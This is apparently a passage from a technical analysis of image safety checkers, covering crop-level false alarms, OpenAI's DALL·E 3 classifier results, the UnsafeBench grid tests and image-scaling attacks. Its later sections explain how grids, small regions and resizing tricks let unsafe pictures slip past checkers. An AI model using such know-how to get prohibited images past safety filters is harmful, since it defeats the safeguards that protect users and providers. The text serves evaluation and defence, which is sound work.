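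Errors on real crops are not independent. Without assuming independence, the rate for whole pictures can lie anywhere between α and nα, here between 1% and 11%. It is 1% if the errors all fall on the same pictures, so that the checker wrongly flags either all eleven crops or none. It is 11% if no picture has more than one wrongly flagged crop. Carbonneau and colleagues give an extreme example of the second case, in which a classifier gets 1% of the instances wrong in every negative bag. It is then wrong about every bag, even though it is right about 99% of the instances. With 100 instances per bag, it would be wrong about 63% of the bags if its errors were independent, and about 1% if they were concentrated in as few bags as possible.

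The eleven crops of one picture overlap heavily. Their areas add up to 4.5 times the picture's area, and every point in its central ninth appears in eight of them. If the network mistakes a beige cushion in the middle for skin in one crop, it may well do the same in several others. Even crops that don't overlap share the same lighting and often the same person. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in the same pictures, so the real rate is somewhere between 1% and 10.5%.

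*The Use of Multiplicity Corrections, Order Statistics and Generalized Family-Wise Statistics* describes how geneticists estimate an effective number of independent tests when their tests are correlated, and use that number in the formula. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of safe crops and 5% of safe pictures, its eleven crops would behave like about five independent ones.

A tester can choose a threshold without knowing the correlation by running all the crops from a large set of safe pictures through the checker and counting how many pictures it blocks. Jin and colleagues' detector flagged 97.52% of pornographic pictures at a false positive rate of 1% for whole pictures, and 98.18% at a rate of 1.49%.

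The correction grows with the number of crops. *Small data deep learning methodology for in-field disease detection* (2024) describes a system that looks for blight in 4000 × 6000 pixel photographs by judging 117 overlapping windows. If each window had a 1% error rate and the errors were independent, the system would raise a false alarm on 69% of healthy photographs. It therefore reports disease only if the highest score is at least 0.8, so that a single weak false positive doesn't decide the result.

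A stricter threshold is most likely to cause misses when the prohibited content is small. A large figure in the centre can exceed the threshold in any of several crops, but something small in a corner appears in only three of the eleven regions, and only one of those shows it at double size.

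## OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E 3

Jin and colleagues taught their detector about small regions by drawing boxes on 33,000 pictures. In 2023, OpenAI had a similar problem with DALL·E 3, because some generated pictures were harmless except for a small offensive area. OpenAI made its training examples automatically by pasting racy pictures into harmless ones ("racy" is its word for nudity and other sexual content). The October 2023 system card gives test results after each change to the classifier, so readers can compare the effect of these examples with that of better labels and extra crops.

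### Cleaner labels

OpenAI trained only the small model that scores CLIP's embeddings, and this model needed many labelled pictures. At first, OpenAI labelled each picture by running its written request through a text moderation tool. Many of these labels were wrong, because requests and pictures don't always match.

To correct wrong labels in its dataset, OpenAI used a Microsoft tool that scores how likely a picture is to be racy. The tool also gives a yes-or-no verdict, but OpenAI found this unreliable for its purposes. Instead, it ranked the pictures in each category by score, checked an evenly spread sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose a threshold for relabelling the dataset. Some errors probably remained. For example, a picture with a small racy area would still be labelled safe if Microsoft's tool gave it a low score.

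### Pasted regions and harmless controls

OpenAI made the pasted examples from 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy pictures. It used an already trained classifier to choose racy pictures with high scores and non-racy ones with low scores, which made wrong labels less likely. It then pasted a racy picture into a random region covering 20% of each non-racy picture.

If every training picture with a pasted region were unsafe, the classifier could learn to detect the pasting instead of the racy content. A pasted rectangle has hard edges, and its light and colours rarely match the surroundings. A classifier that relied on these signs would do well in training but miss small racy regions in generated pictures, which have no such edges. It might also block harmless collages.

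OpenAI therefore made a harmless control for each unsafe example by filling the same region of the same non-racy picture with another non-racy picture. If controls and unsafe examples are equally common, a picture with a visible paste has a 50% chance of being unsafe, instead of 100%. The background and the region's position are also the same in both versions, so the classifier can only tell them apart by the region's content.

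Since the encoder stays the same, training on the pasted pictures can only help the small model use information that the embedding already contains. Abbasi and colleagues' results for small objects suggest that the embedding does contain some usable information.

A region that covers 20% of the picture is not very small. In a 224 × 224 copy, a square region of that size is about 100 pixels wide, or seven patches. The 64-pixel object in a 1024 × 1024 picture is one patch wide in such a copy and covers 0.4% of the area. The pasted region is therefore about 50 times as large as that object, and more than three times as large as a panel in a 4 × 4 grid.

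The card doesn't describe how OpenAI filled the region, and the racy content may take up only part of it. If the software shrinks a whole racy picture to fit, and explicit content fills a quarter of that picture, the explicit content covers 5% of the final frame. If the software instead cuts out a piece of the picture, some pieces may show nothing racy, and those examples will have the wrong label.

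### Results on hard64

OpenAI measured the effect on hard64, a test set of 64 unsafe pictures, many with small offensive regions. The table also shows results for two other test sets, alpha and eval1. Each row includes the changes from the rows above, and the picture counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Change to the classifier | hard64: unsafe pictures flagged | hard64: true positive rate | alpha: true positive rate | eval1: false positive rate |
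|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 1.6% | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 | 10.9% | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Cleaner labels | 24 | 37.5% | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 | 48.4% | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Pasted regions | 41 | 64.1% | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Three crops | 50 | 78.1% | 93.9% | 10.4% |

Cleaner labels added 17 pictures, more than pasted regions (10) or three crops (9). More cleaned data added another 7. Almost half of the total improvement therefore came from better and more plentiful labels, which OpenAI did not introduce specifically for small regions. Cleaner labels may have helped because a harmless request can produce a picture with an unexpected racy detail. The original method labelled such pictures as safe, which trained the classifier to ignore the kind of content that hard64 tests.

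The true positive rate on eval1 stayed between 87.4% and 88.9% throughout, while the false positive rate fell by more than half, so a lower threshold doesn't explain the improvement.

The ranking of the remedies depends partly on the order in which OpenAI applied them, because the later ones had fewer misses left to correct. Cleaner labels caught 17 of the 57 pictures that the classifier still missed, or 30%. Pasted regions caught 10 of 33, also 30%, and three crops caught 9 of 23, or 39%. OpenAI also tried three crops on the baseline classifier, where they caught only one more picture, which suggests that extra crops help little if the classifier doesn't recognise what they show.

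The pasted regions mainly helped on hard64, where they raised the rate by almost 16 percentage points. The rate on alpha stayed at 92.5%. OpenAI also reports the AUC, the chance that a random unsafe picture scores higher than a random safe one. On alpha it rose from 82.6% to 85.1%, so there was some general benefit. On eval1 it went from 95.7% to 95.6%, so a developer who looked only at eval1 would have had no reason to keep the pasted regions.

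With 64 pictures, each one changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points. Even if hard64 were a random sample of difficult pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the final rate would run from about 67% to 86%. The difference between 10 extra pictures and 9 is far too small to show which of the two remedies works better.

The gain from pasted regions is also a net figure: the number of pictures only the new classifier caught, minus the number only the old one caught. If those numbers were ten and zero, luck is an unlikely explanation. If they were twenty and ten, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. OpenAI doesn't publish the results for individual pictures that would show what the two numbers were.

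The set is probably not a random sample either. The baseline catches only one picture in 64, which suggests that OpenAI chose pictures the early classifier had missed, and almost any change to a classifier will catch some of those. OpenAI also gives no results by region size, so it is unclear whether the 14 pictures that the final classifier missed had the smallest regions or were difficult for another reason.

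### Three crops and the highest score

OpenAI normally gave the classifier only the centre crop. For a picture that isn't square, it added a crop at each end of the longer edge and used the highest of the three scores, which has the same effect as the any-positive rule. In a 1792 × 1024 picture, the three crops cover the whole width, including the 43% that the centre crop leaves out. Neighbouring crops overlap by 640 pixels, so anything up to that width appears whole in at least one crop.

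Objects appear at the same size in these crops as in the centre crop, because each crop has the full height of the wide picture. The 64-pixel object is still 14 pixels wide. Jin and colleagues' half-size crops would double its width.

In a square picture the three crops are identical, so they can't help. The nine extra hard64 pictures caught with the crops must therefore be wide or tall. In most of them the offensive region probably lay outside the centre crop, although a side crop could also help by showing the region with different surroundings.

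Three crops cover the whole picture only if the longer edge is at most three times the shorter one. At exactly 3:1 the crops don't overlap, so an object on a border is split between two of them. Three crops would cover 37.5% of an 8:1 strip, the widest shape Google's generator can make.

### The unchanged false positive rate

Extra crops usually add false alarms, as happened with Jin and colleagues' eleven regions. If errors on the three crops were independent, the false positive rate on eval1 would rise from 10.4% to about 28%, but OpenAI reports that it stayed at 10.4%.

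The true positive rate on eval1 also stayed the same, at 88.1%, after the final crops. The baseline classifier's true and false positive rates didn't change either, at 88.9% and 22.3%. This is probably because eval1 consists mostly or entirely of square pictures, though OpenAI may instead have reused the old figures without rerunning the test. In both cases, the 10.4% doesn't show that using three crops adds no false alarms. A tester would have to count false alarms on wide and tall pictures separately. Alpha must contain some of those, since three crops raised its true positive rate, but OpenAI doesn't report a false positive rate for alpha.

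A false alarm did less harm in DALL·E 3 than in a system that simply blocks the picture. When the classifier flagged a picture, OpenAI's software could submit the request again and use the same classifier during generation to steer the new picture away from racy content. Among requests designed to provoke unintended racy pictures, the share that produced one fell to 0.7%. OpenAI's evaluations relied on output classifiers, though, so the 0.7% may leave out pictures with small racy areas that those classifiers missed. Steering can't correct such misses either, since it starts only if the classifier flags the first picture.

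### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a different output check for the image generator built into GPT-4o. It combines classifiers for child sexual abuse material with a guard model, a model that takes both images and text as input and checks images against a written policy. OpenAI trained its guard model to reason about the company's content policies before classifying an image.

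The addendum's main results are for the whole system. On examples from outside testers, blocking both requests and pictures gave a safe outcome 95.5% of the time. Adding the chatbot's own refusals raised this to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests that went through fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. The safe-outcome rates can't be compared with the 78.1% on hard64, because an outcome also counts as safe if the system blocks the request or the generator produces a harmless picture.

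OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, the company's internal reasoning model for safety. For image generation, the model makes "dynamic, step-wise evaluations of outputs". The announcement doesn't explain whether the steps are stages of generation, questions about the policy or parts of the picture. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its public model of the same type. A specialised classifier like the one for DALL·E 3 may therefore be a better checker than a reasoning model.

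The most informative successor to the 2023 results is in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which gives separate results for the output check. OpenAI wrote requests designed to produce prohibited pictures, and an automated grader judged the results. Thinking mode, in which the generator reasons and uses tools before it makes a picture, has its own column:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
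|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures the grader considered prohibited | 685 | 464 |
| Of these, flagged by the output check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Flagged only by the check on the request | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Thinking mode produces fewer prohibited pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. But the output check misses a larger share of the prohibited pictures that remain, possibly because they are less obvious. The check on the request makes up for some of these misses, but it is unlikely to help when a small prohibited detail appears that nobody asked for.

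The true positive rates of 87.3% and 76.9% cover only pictures that the grader labelled as prohibited. If the grader misses a small prohibited region, the picture counts as safe and doesn't lower the rate. OpenAI had the grader judge every picture ten times and used the consensus, which reduces random errors but can make this problem worse. Suppose the grader detects a small region in 30% of independent readings. At least six of the ten readings would then detect it only 5% of the time, but at least one would do so 97% of the time. For small regions, a tester would do better to look at every picture with a positive reading, or to insert the regions deliberately and record where they are.

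The card describes one test that must depend on fine detail. A bioweapons expert found that a few pictures, such as infographics, were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI then tested its output check on 772 pictures in this risk category. It says the results were comparable to those of its text-based checks but publishes no figures. The harmful part of an infographic may be a few lines of small print, so results by text size would be useful.

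OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, returns to reporting results for the system as a whole. The share of test requests that led to a prohibited picture the user would see was 1.09% with the Sunburst version of the model and 1.41% with the Flare version, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The card doesn't separate pictures that the output check blocked from requests that an earlier check blocked.

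For sexual content, the kind the DALL·E 3 classifier looked for, the shares were 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%, which match one, two and four pictures out of 193. None of the differences in prohibited pictures shown to users was statistically significant, and OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

Neither 2026 card gives results by region size, layout or resolution. The cards also don't state the guard model's input resolution or whether it uses crops. They don't report how often the output check blocks safe pictures, so readers can't compare the check with the 2023 classifier at the same false positive rate.

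OpenAI also offers checkers that other companies can use. Its free moderation model accepts pictures, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives performance figures only for text. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that a new classifier for child sexual abuse material would give reviewers 48% fewer pictures to examine while finding about as many abusive ones as OpenAI's existing system, which means far fewer false alarms. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive pictures both systems miss, or whether the abusive content in those pictures tends to be in small regions.

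OpenAI's newest image generator, Images 2.6, gives the company a practical reason to test small panels. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), it makes an animation by generating a sprite sheet, a set of consecutive frames that software plays in a loop. If the frames share one picture and the output check processes that picture as a whole, each frame gets only a fraction of the pixels, although the user will watch it at full size. Checking each frame separately would avoid this, but a sheet of 16 frames would need 16 checks instead of one. Mediasat puts OpenAI's total output at 4 billion pictures a week, so even one extra check per picture would add 4 billion checks a week.

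## The UnsafeBench test of pictures in grids

None of OpenAI's published tests reports results for pictures with several panels, but an academic benchmark tested a small number of them directly. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight checkers on about 10,000 real and generated pictures. The checkers often misjudged generated pictures laid out in grids, so the researchers rebuilt some ordinary photographs as grids to test whether the layout was responsible.

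### The pictures and the checkers

The benchmark's 11 unsafe categories, taken from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL·E, are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. With some help from a language model, Qu and colleagues turned the category definitions into 158 search terms. They used these to search LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures that users had made, mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two team members labelled each picture, and a third joined in when they disagreed. After the team excluded pictures it couldn't classify, such as blurry ones, 5,060 real and 5,086 generated pictures remained, according to the UnsafeBench project page. Of these, 4,048 are unsafe.

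The labellers agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), so some of the checkers' apparent errors are matters of opinion. The safe pictures came from the same search terms as the unsafe ones, so the two groups are harder to tell apart than the safe and unsafe pictures a provider's checker normally receives.

Five of the eight checkers are small, specialised models, including the Stable Diffusion checker. NSFW_Detector is a small network that looks for sexual content in CLIP embeddings. Q16 compares a picture's CLIP embedding with two learned embeddings, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones. MultiHeaded puts five small classifiers on top of CLIP, and NudeNet is a convolutional network that doesn't use CLIP. The other three checkers are general vision-language models: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues gave each model three differently worded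 instructions for every picture and took the majority verdict.

They scored the checkers with F1, which combines misses and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe pictures the checker flags, FP the number of safe pictures it flags, and FN the number of unsafe pictures it misses. A perfect checker scores 1. Like an agreement rate, F1 doesn't show which kind of error a checker makes. For hateful pictures, Q16 scored 0.533 and GPT-4V 0.423, but Q16 missed 30.6% of them and GPT-4V missed 14.4%. GPT-4V scored lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe pictures in that category, compared with 16.6% for Q16. Fifty-eight hateful pictures, including some with swastika tattoos, got past both checkers. A tattoo usually fills a small part of a picture, so size may have contributed to these misses, but the benchmark doesn't record size.

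For sexual content, which seven of the checkers cover, the F1 scores were:

| Checker | Real pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, both trained on real pictures, did worse on generated pictures than on real ones, while MultiHeaded, trained on 800 generated pictures, did better. Training data can't be the only factor, since LLaVA improved even more without such training. F1 also depends on the share of unsafe pictures in the sample, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable.

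### Clusters of errors

To find out what made the generated pictures difficult, Qu and colleagues collected the sexual pictures that the Stable Diffusion checker, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet had misjudged. They converted each picture to a CLIP embedding, which is a list of numbers, and used the k-means algorithm to group the embeddings so that each was close to its group's average. They made four groups for each type of error, separately for real and generated pictures, and looked at the picture closest to each group's average.

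The generated pictures that the checkers wrongly passed fell into four groups. The central picture was a grid in two groups and artistic nudity in the other two. The grids usually had four or nine panels. The two groups with a grid at the centre contain just over half of these misses, but the actual share of grids may be different, because one central picture may not represent its whole group.

The clusters also don't show that grids are harder for the checkers than other pictures. If grids were just as common among the generated pictures that the checkers judged correctly, the layout would make no difference. Qu and colleagues don't report how common grids were among those pictures, and they treat the effect of grids as a hypothesis that needs its own test.

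### Rebuilding photographs as grids

For that test, Qu and colleagues took 20 sexual and 20 violent photographs from LAION-5B. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet had classified the sexual ones correctly, as had Q16 the violent ones. The researchers rebuilt each photograph as a 2 × 2, a 3 × 3 and a 4 × 4 grid. To test the effect of artistic style, they also used Stable Diffusion to make six oil-painting versions of each. The editing sometimes changed what a picture showed, so they inspected the results and kept only 17 of the 40 photographs, with 51 grids and 102 painted versions.

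The share of correct verdicts generally fell as the number of panels grew. Qu and colleagues show the shares only on a graph with one curve for each checker, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

UnsafeBench describes the grids only briefly, with "each smaller image serving as a part of the grid". The description mentions no other pictures, so each panel is most likely a small copy of the whole photograph. The phrase could also mean that the researchers cut the photograph into pieces and made a grid of those. Either way, they don't appear to have added panels from harmless pictures.

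The test therefore provides little evidence about dilution, the effect of harmless surroundings on an embedding. If unsafe content fills 30% of a photograph, it also fills 30% of a grid made of copies of that photograph. In the toy model for the Stable Diffusion checker, the unsafe content's weight and the score would stay the same, so the drop in accuracy must have another cause.

Loss of detail is an obvious possible explanation. If a checker takes a 224 × 224 pixel input, a figure that spans a quarter of a photograph's width is 56 pixels wide when the photograph is checked alone, but 28 pixels wide in a 2 × 2 grid, 19 in a 3 × 3 grid and 14 in a 4 × 4 grid.

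The layout itself could also make a checker misjudge a grid, even if every panel were large and sharp. A checker that learned from single photographs may respond unpredictably to sixteen small ones with borders between them. CLIP learned from captions, and people may caption such a picture as a collage or a set, which could move its embedding away from the content of the panels.

A grid of copies is unusual, but it resembles the sprite sheets that OpenAI's Images 2.6 makes for animations, in which consecutive frames look almost the same. A grid with one unsafe panel and fifteen harmless ones is probably harder for a checker, because the harmless panels dilute the unsafe one in addition to the loss of detail. The test may therefore understate how often checkers miss unsafe content in mixed grids.

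The sample is also very small. Each checker probably judged only the photographs in its own category, so it judged fewer than 17. Qu and colleagues don't say how many of the 17 were sexual and how many violent. If eight were sexual, each one would change NudeNet's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and five correct out of eight would have a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 86%. The other 23 photographs were excluded because of their painted versions. Shrinking a photograph doesn't change what it shows, so the grid test could probably have used all 40, which would have reduced this uncertainty.

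Another problem is that Qu and colleagues started with photographs that the checkers had judged correctly, so accuracy began at 100% and could only fall. If some scores were barely above the threshold, even a trivial change, such as a slightly different crop, would turn a few correct verdicts into misses. The steady decline with grid size suggests that the grids had a real effect, but without a comparison group it is impossible to say how much of the decline they caused.

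In the peer-reviewed version of *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) write that grids and artistic styles "might disrupt" a checker's predictions. In the first version, they state this as a fact.

### Vision-language models and neighbouring panels

A separate experiment compared the effects of neighbouring panels and lost detail, although it used ordinary questions instead of safety verdicts. In *Muffin or Chihuahua?*, Fan, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced MultipanelVQA, a benchmark of 6,600 questions about multi-panel pictures. They made most of the pictures by placing two to eight smaller ones on a blank canvas. They used only small pictures that all eight tested models could interpret correctly when shown alone, so any errors had to come from combining the pictures.

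Each picture has three questions. One asks whether any or all of the panels contain something, one asks about the content of a panel in a given position, and one asks for the position of the panel that fits a description. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

| | Do any or all panels contain it? | What is in this panel? | Which panel fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.8 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
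| GPT-4o | 94.3 | 83.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4V | 84.8 | 62.5 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 81.0 | 72.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 76.9 | 58.7 | 36.6 |
| Random guessing | 47.2 | 43.5 | 24.4 |

An output checker has to decide whether any panel is unsafe, which is closest to the question in the first column. GPT-4o was almost as good as humans at that question and made its larger errors on questions about position. A checker that uses the any-positive rule doesn't need to know where the unsafe panel is, so GPT-4o's average of 75.5% over all three questions probably understates how well it did this task.

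These models are now more than two years old, and their scores are no guide to what current models can do. The way Fan and colleagues separated the causes of the errors is more useful today. They took the questions about one panel's content and showed each model three versions of the picture:

1. the complete picture with all its panels
2. the same canvas with every other panel removed, so that the remaining one kept its size and position
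3. the remaining panel on its own, as a full picture

The second version removes the neighbouring pictures, and the third also adds pixels. Every model improved from the first version to the second, and every model answered correctly in the third. For most models, removing the neighbours helped more than adding pixels.

This doesn't necessarily mean that a safety checker would benefit more from isolated panels than from larger ones. Isolating a panel helped partly because the model no longer had to work out which panel the question referred to, and a checker doesn't have to do that anyway. The pictures also had at most eight panels. Lost detail could matter more in a 4 × 4 grid, where each panel has fewer pixels.

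Other results from Fan and colleagues do suggest that neighbouring panels interfere with each other. When the panels looked less alike, accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points for Gemini Pro Vision and by 3.5 for GPT-4o. Enlarging the panels within the same layout changed the two models' accuracy by +0.2 and −1.6 points respectively. All eight models did worse as the number of panels increased. Seven of the eight found regular grids easier than irregular layouts, so a checker that does well on grids may still have trouble with posters and comic pages.

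### A test that separates the causes

A tester could combine the two experiments by making four versions of each unsafe picture. The table describes the versions for a 4 × 4 grid and a checker with a 224 × 224 input.

| Version | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| The original picture | |
| The picture shrunk to 56 × 56 and enlarged again | It loses detail |
| A grid of 16 copies | The layout changes |
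| A grid with one copy and 15 harmless pictures | Harmless panels replace 15 copies |

Suppose the checker flags 90% of the originals, 75% of the blurred pictures, 70% of the grids of copies and 30% of the mixed grids. Lost detail then accounts for 15 percentage points of the drop, layout for 5 and harmless panels for 40. This would suggest that the developer should have the checker judge each panel separately. If layout caused most of the drop instead, training on grids might be enough.

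The second step measures the effect of smaller objects as well as the effect of the layout, because an enlarged blurry picture fills all 256 patches while each copy in the grid gets only 16. A fifth version, using the single panel on a blank canvas from Fan and colleagues' experiment, would help separate these effects because it has small objects but no neighbouring panels.

The tester should start with all unsafe pictures, including those the checker misses at full size, to avoid the selection problem in Qu and colleagues' test. The unsafe panel should appear in every position equally often. The test also needs grids made only of harmless pictures, because otherwise a checker that flagged every grid would get a perfect score.

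A test needs far more than 17 pictures. Suppose one version makes the checker miss 15% of the pictures it previously flagged, but flag 5% that it previously missed (both as shares of all the pictures). A tester would need about 155 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. UnsafeBench alone has 1,832 unsafe real pictures, and software can turn them into grids.

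### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues responded to the weaknesses they found by training their own checker, PerspectiveVision. Its main version is LLaVA with additional training on 80% of the UnsafeBench pictures, about half of which are AI-generated. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small number of parameters to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged.

PerspectiveVision takes a picture and a list of prohibited categories, and returns a verdict and the category the picture violates. To make it follow the list, Qu and colleagues paired some unsafe training pictures with lists that left out the relevant category, and labelled those pictures safe. A provider can therefore choose which categories to block without retraining the model.

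They tested it on the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench and on five other datasets. The table shows some of the F1 scores. "MultiHeaded pictures" are the 800 generated pictures used to train the MultiHeaded checker.

| Checker | UnsafeBench test pictures | MultiHeaded pictures | All generated pictures | All six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision (LLaVA) | 0.844 | 0.675 | 0.790 | 0.836 |
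| CLIP with newly trained classifiers | 0.859 | 0.654 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.577 | 0.665 | 0.830 |
| Q16 and MultiHeaded combined | 0.635 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.823 |

On generated pictures, PerspectiveVision clearly beat GPT-4V, but so did simple classifiers that Qu and colleagues trained on CLIP embeddings of the same pictures, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training data rather than the larger model. LLaVA's advantage is clearer across all six datasets.

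The generated pictures in the UnsafeBench test are easier for PerspectiveVision because they come from Lexica, like those in the training data. PerspectiveVision scored only 0.675 on the MultiHeaded pictures, which it had not been trained on. The combination of Q16 and MultiHeaded did better on them, but only because MultiHeaded had been trained on those pictures.

Qu and colleagues don't report a new grid test with PerspectiveVision. The training pictures from Lexica include grids, so the model may have learned to handle them. But its higher score on generated pictures could just as well come from better recognition of artistic nudity or some other feature of those pictures. Testing it on the 51 existing grids would have given at least a first indication of whether it handles grids better.

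### Judging panels one by one

A checker could also cut a grid along its borders and judge each panel separately. In a 1024 × 1024 picture with a 4 × 4 grid, each panel is 256 pixels wide, so it would shrink only slightly to fit a 224-pixel encoder and would lose little detail. Cutting also removes the other panels, which addresses both the unfamiliar layout and the dilution they cause.

Checking the pieces separately takes sixteen extra readings and, as with Jin and colleagues' eleven regions, causes more false alarms. The checker also has to find the borders, which is easy in a grid with white gaps but harder in a collage with overlapping pictures. If it cuts in the wrong place, it may split the unsafe content between two pieces.

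Even if a picture is cut perfectly into its panels, judging them one by one misses any meaning that comes only from seeing them together. The DALL·E policy that UnsafeBench uses counts comparisons of certain groups of people to animals or objects as hateful. A picture with a portrait in one panel and an animal in the other can make such a comparison, although neither panel is hateful alone. A comic strip can show someone planning an attack even though each panel looks harmless, and a slogan can run across several panels with one word in each.

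Checkers can also flag safe pictures, as Jin and colleagues found with nude artworks. For example, a poster that teaches people to recognise and report hateful symbols may show one in a panel, and a checker that judges only that panel would flag it.

Adding a shrunken copy of the whole picture to the panel crops only partly solves this. The copy shows the panels together, but its text may be illegible and its faces unrecognisable. If the checker judges each crop separately and keeps only the scores, it can't combine a word it could read in one crop with a face it could recognise in another. To judge the combination, a model needs sharp versions of all the relevant panels at once, and it needs to know their order.

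## Pictures whose content changes with scale

When a checker shrinks a picture, it can change what the picture shows, whereas shrinking a grid blurs each panel but leaves its content roughly the same. Some resizing methods skip most of the original pixels, so the small copy can contain patterns that the original lacks. In other pictures, a word or symbol that is hard to see at full size becomes obvious in a small or blurred copy.

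### How resizing creates false patterns

When software shrinks a picture from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224, each output pixel covers a block about 4.57 source pixels wide and tall, or about 21 pixels in total. Resizing methods differ in how many of those 21 they use.

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the single source pixel closest to the centre of the block. Plain bilinear resizing blends the four source pixels around that centre. If the centre lies a fraction a of the way from the left pair to the right pair, and a fraction b of the way from the top pair to the bottom pair, the output is

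(1 − a)(1 − b)p₁ + a(1 − b)p₂ + (1 − a)b p₃ + ab p₄

where p₁ and p₂ are the top pixels and p₃ and p₄ the bottom ones. The other 17 or so pixels don't appear in the formula, so they have no effect on the copy. Area averaging takes the mean of the whole block.

A small copy can only represent patterns that repeat every two output pixels or more, which here means every 9.1 source pixels or more. A finer pattern should fade to an even grey. If the resizer skips pixels, the pattern can instead turn into a coarser one that the original doesn't contain. This effect, called aliasing, also causes the shimmering bands on striped shirts on television. In the copy, stripes that repeat every 5 source pixels become false bands that repeat about every 12 pixels. The table shows how strong these bands are if the brightness of the stripes rises and falls smoothly.

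| Method | Source pixels read per output pixel | Share of the picture read | Contrast of the false bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Plain bilinear | 4 | 19% | 81% to 100% |
| Area averaging | about 21 | 100% | 9% |

Thin lines can disappear when a picture is shrunk. A vertical line one pixel wide is lost unless it lies in a column that the resizing method reads. The chance of that is 22% with nearest-neighbour resizing and 44% with plain bilinear resizing. Small print can therefore lose some strokes and keep others, depending on its position. Area averaging never drops a line completely, but it reduces the line's contrast to 22% of its original value or less.

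The problem grows with the size of the original. For a 4096 × 4096 picture, each output pixel covers about 334 source pixels, but plain bilinear resizing uses only four of them.

A person looking at the full-size picture sees pixels that the resizer skips, so the picture the checker receives can look different. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) studies pictures that someone has deliberately altered to cause this difference. According to a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, nobody had yet reported a real case. Accidental aliasing can affect any checker, but deliberate alteration is mainly a risk for services that moderate uploads, because the user of an image generator doesn't normally control individual pixels.

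### Safer resizing

The simplest defence is a resizer that gives every source pixel some weight, such as area averaging. If one source pixel changes from black (0) to white (255), area averaging changes the output pixel by only about 12, while nearest-neighbour resizing can change it by the full 255. An attacker would have to change so much of the original to make the averaged copy look like a different picture that a person would notice. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that area averaging is slower than the vulnerable methods, which may matter for real-time systems.

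The name of a resizing method doesn't tell a developer whether it is safe, because libraries implement the same method differently. The vulnerable resizers that Quiring and colleagues tested included the bilinear and bicubic methods of OpenCV and TensorFlow, but only the nearest-neighbour method of Pillow, another common image library. Pillow's bilinear method reads a larger area the more it shrinks the picture.

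A developer who trains a checker with one library and runs it with another can therefore get different copies with the same settings. The differences may be small, but in the Stable Diffusion checker a few hundredths in the score can separate a blocked picture from a passed one. It is safer to use the same library, method and size for training, choosing the threshold and checking live pictures. If several programs shrink a picture in turn, each needs an averaging filter, because a later step can't remove false patterns that an earlier one created.

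If a developer can't replace the resizer, a filter can repair the picture before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizer will read with a value calculated from the surrounding pixels, such as their median. *Adversarial Preprocessing* claims in its abstract that its defence "prevents all possible attack variants", and TU Braunschweig adds that people can't see the change it makes.

*Decamouflage* (2020) argued that the two defences from that work are incompatible with existing resizers or reduce picture quality. The loss of quality could matter for a safety checker because a median filter tends to remove thin lines, including the strokes of small print. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) reported getting past four of the five defences it tested. Developers should therefore test a defence against attackers who know how it works.

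### Comparing two versions of a picture

A system can also detect a manipulated picture by shrinking it with both the ordinary resizer and a safer one. If the two copies are clearly different, the picture has probably been manipulated. Quiring and colleagues tested several such comparisons on 585 normal photographs and 585 manipulated ones for each combination of library and resizing method. They used half the pictures to set each detector's threshold at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other half to test the detectors.

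Comparing each picture with its repaired version gave the right verdict 99.8% of the time. Comparing the two after shrinking worked equally well. Another method shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original, and it was right 98.5% of the time. It measures similarity in decibels:

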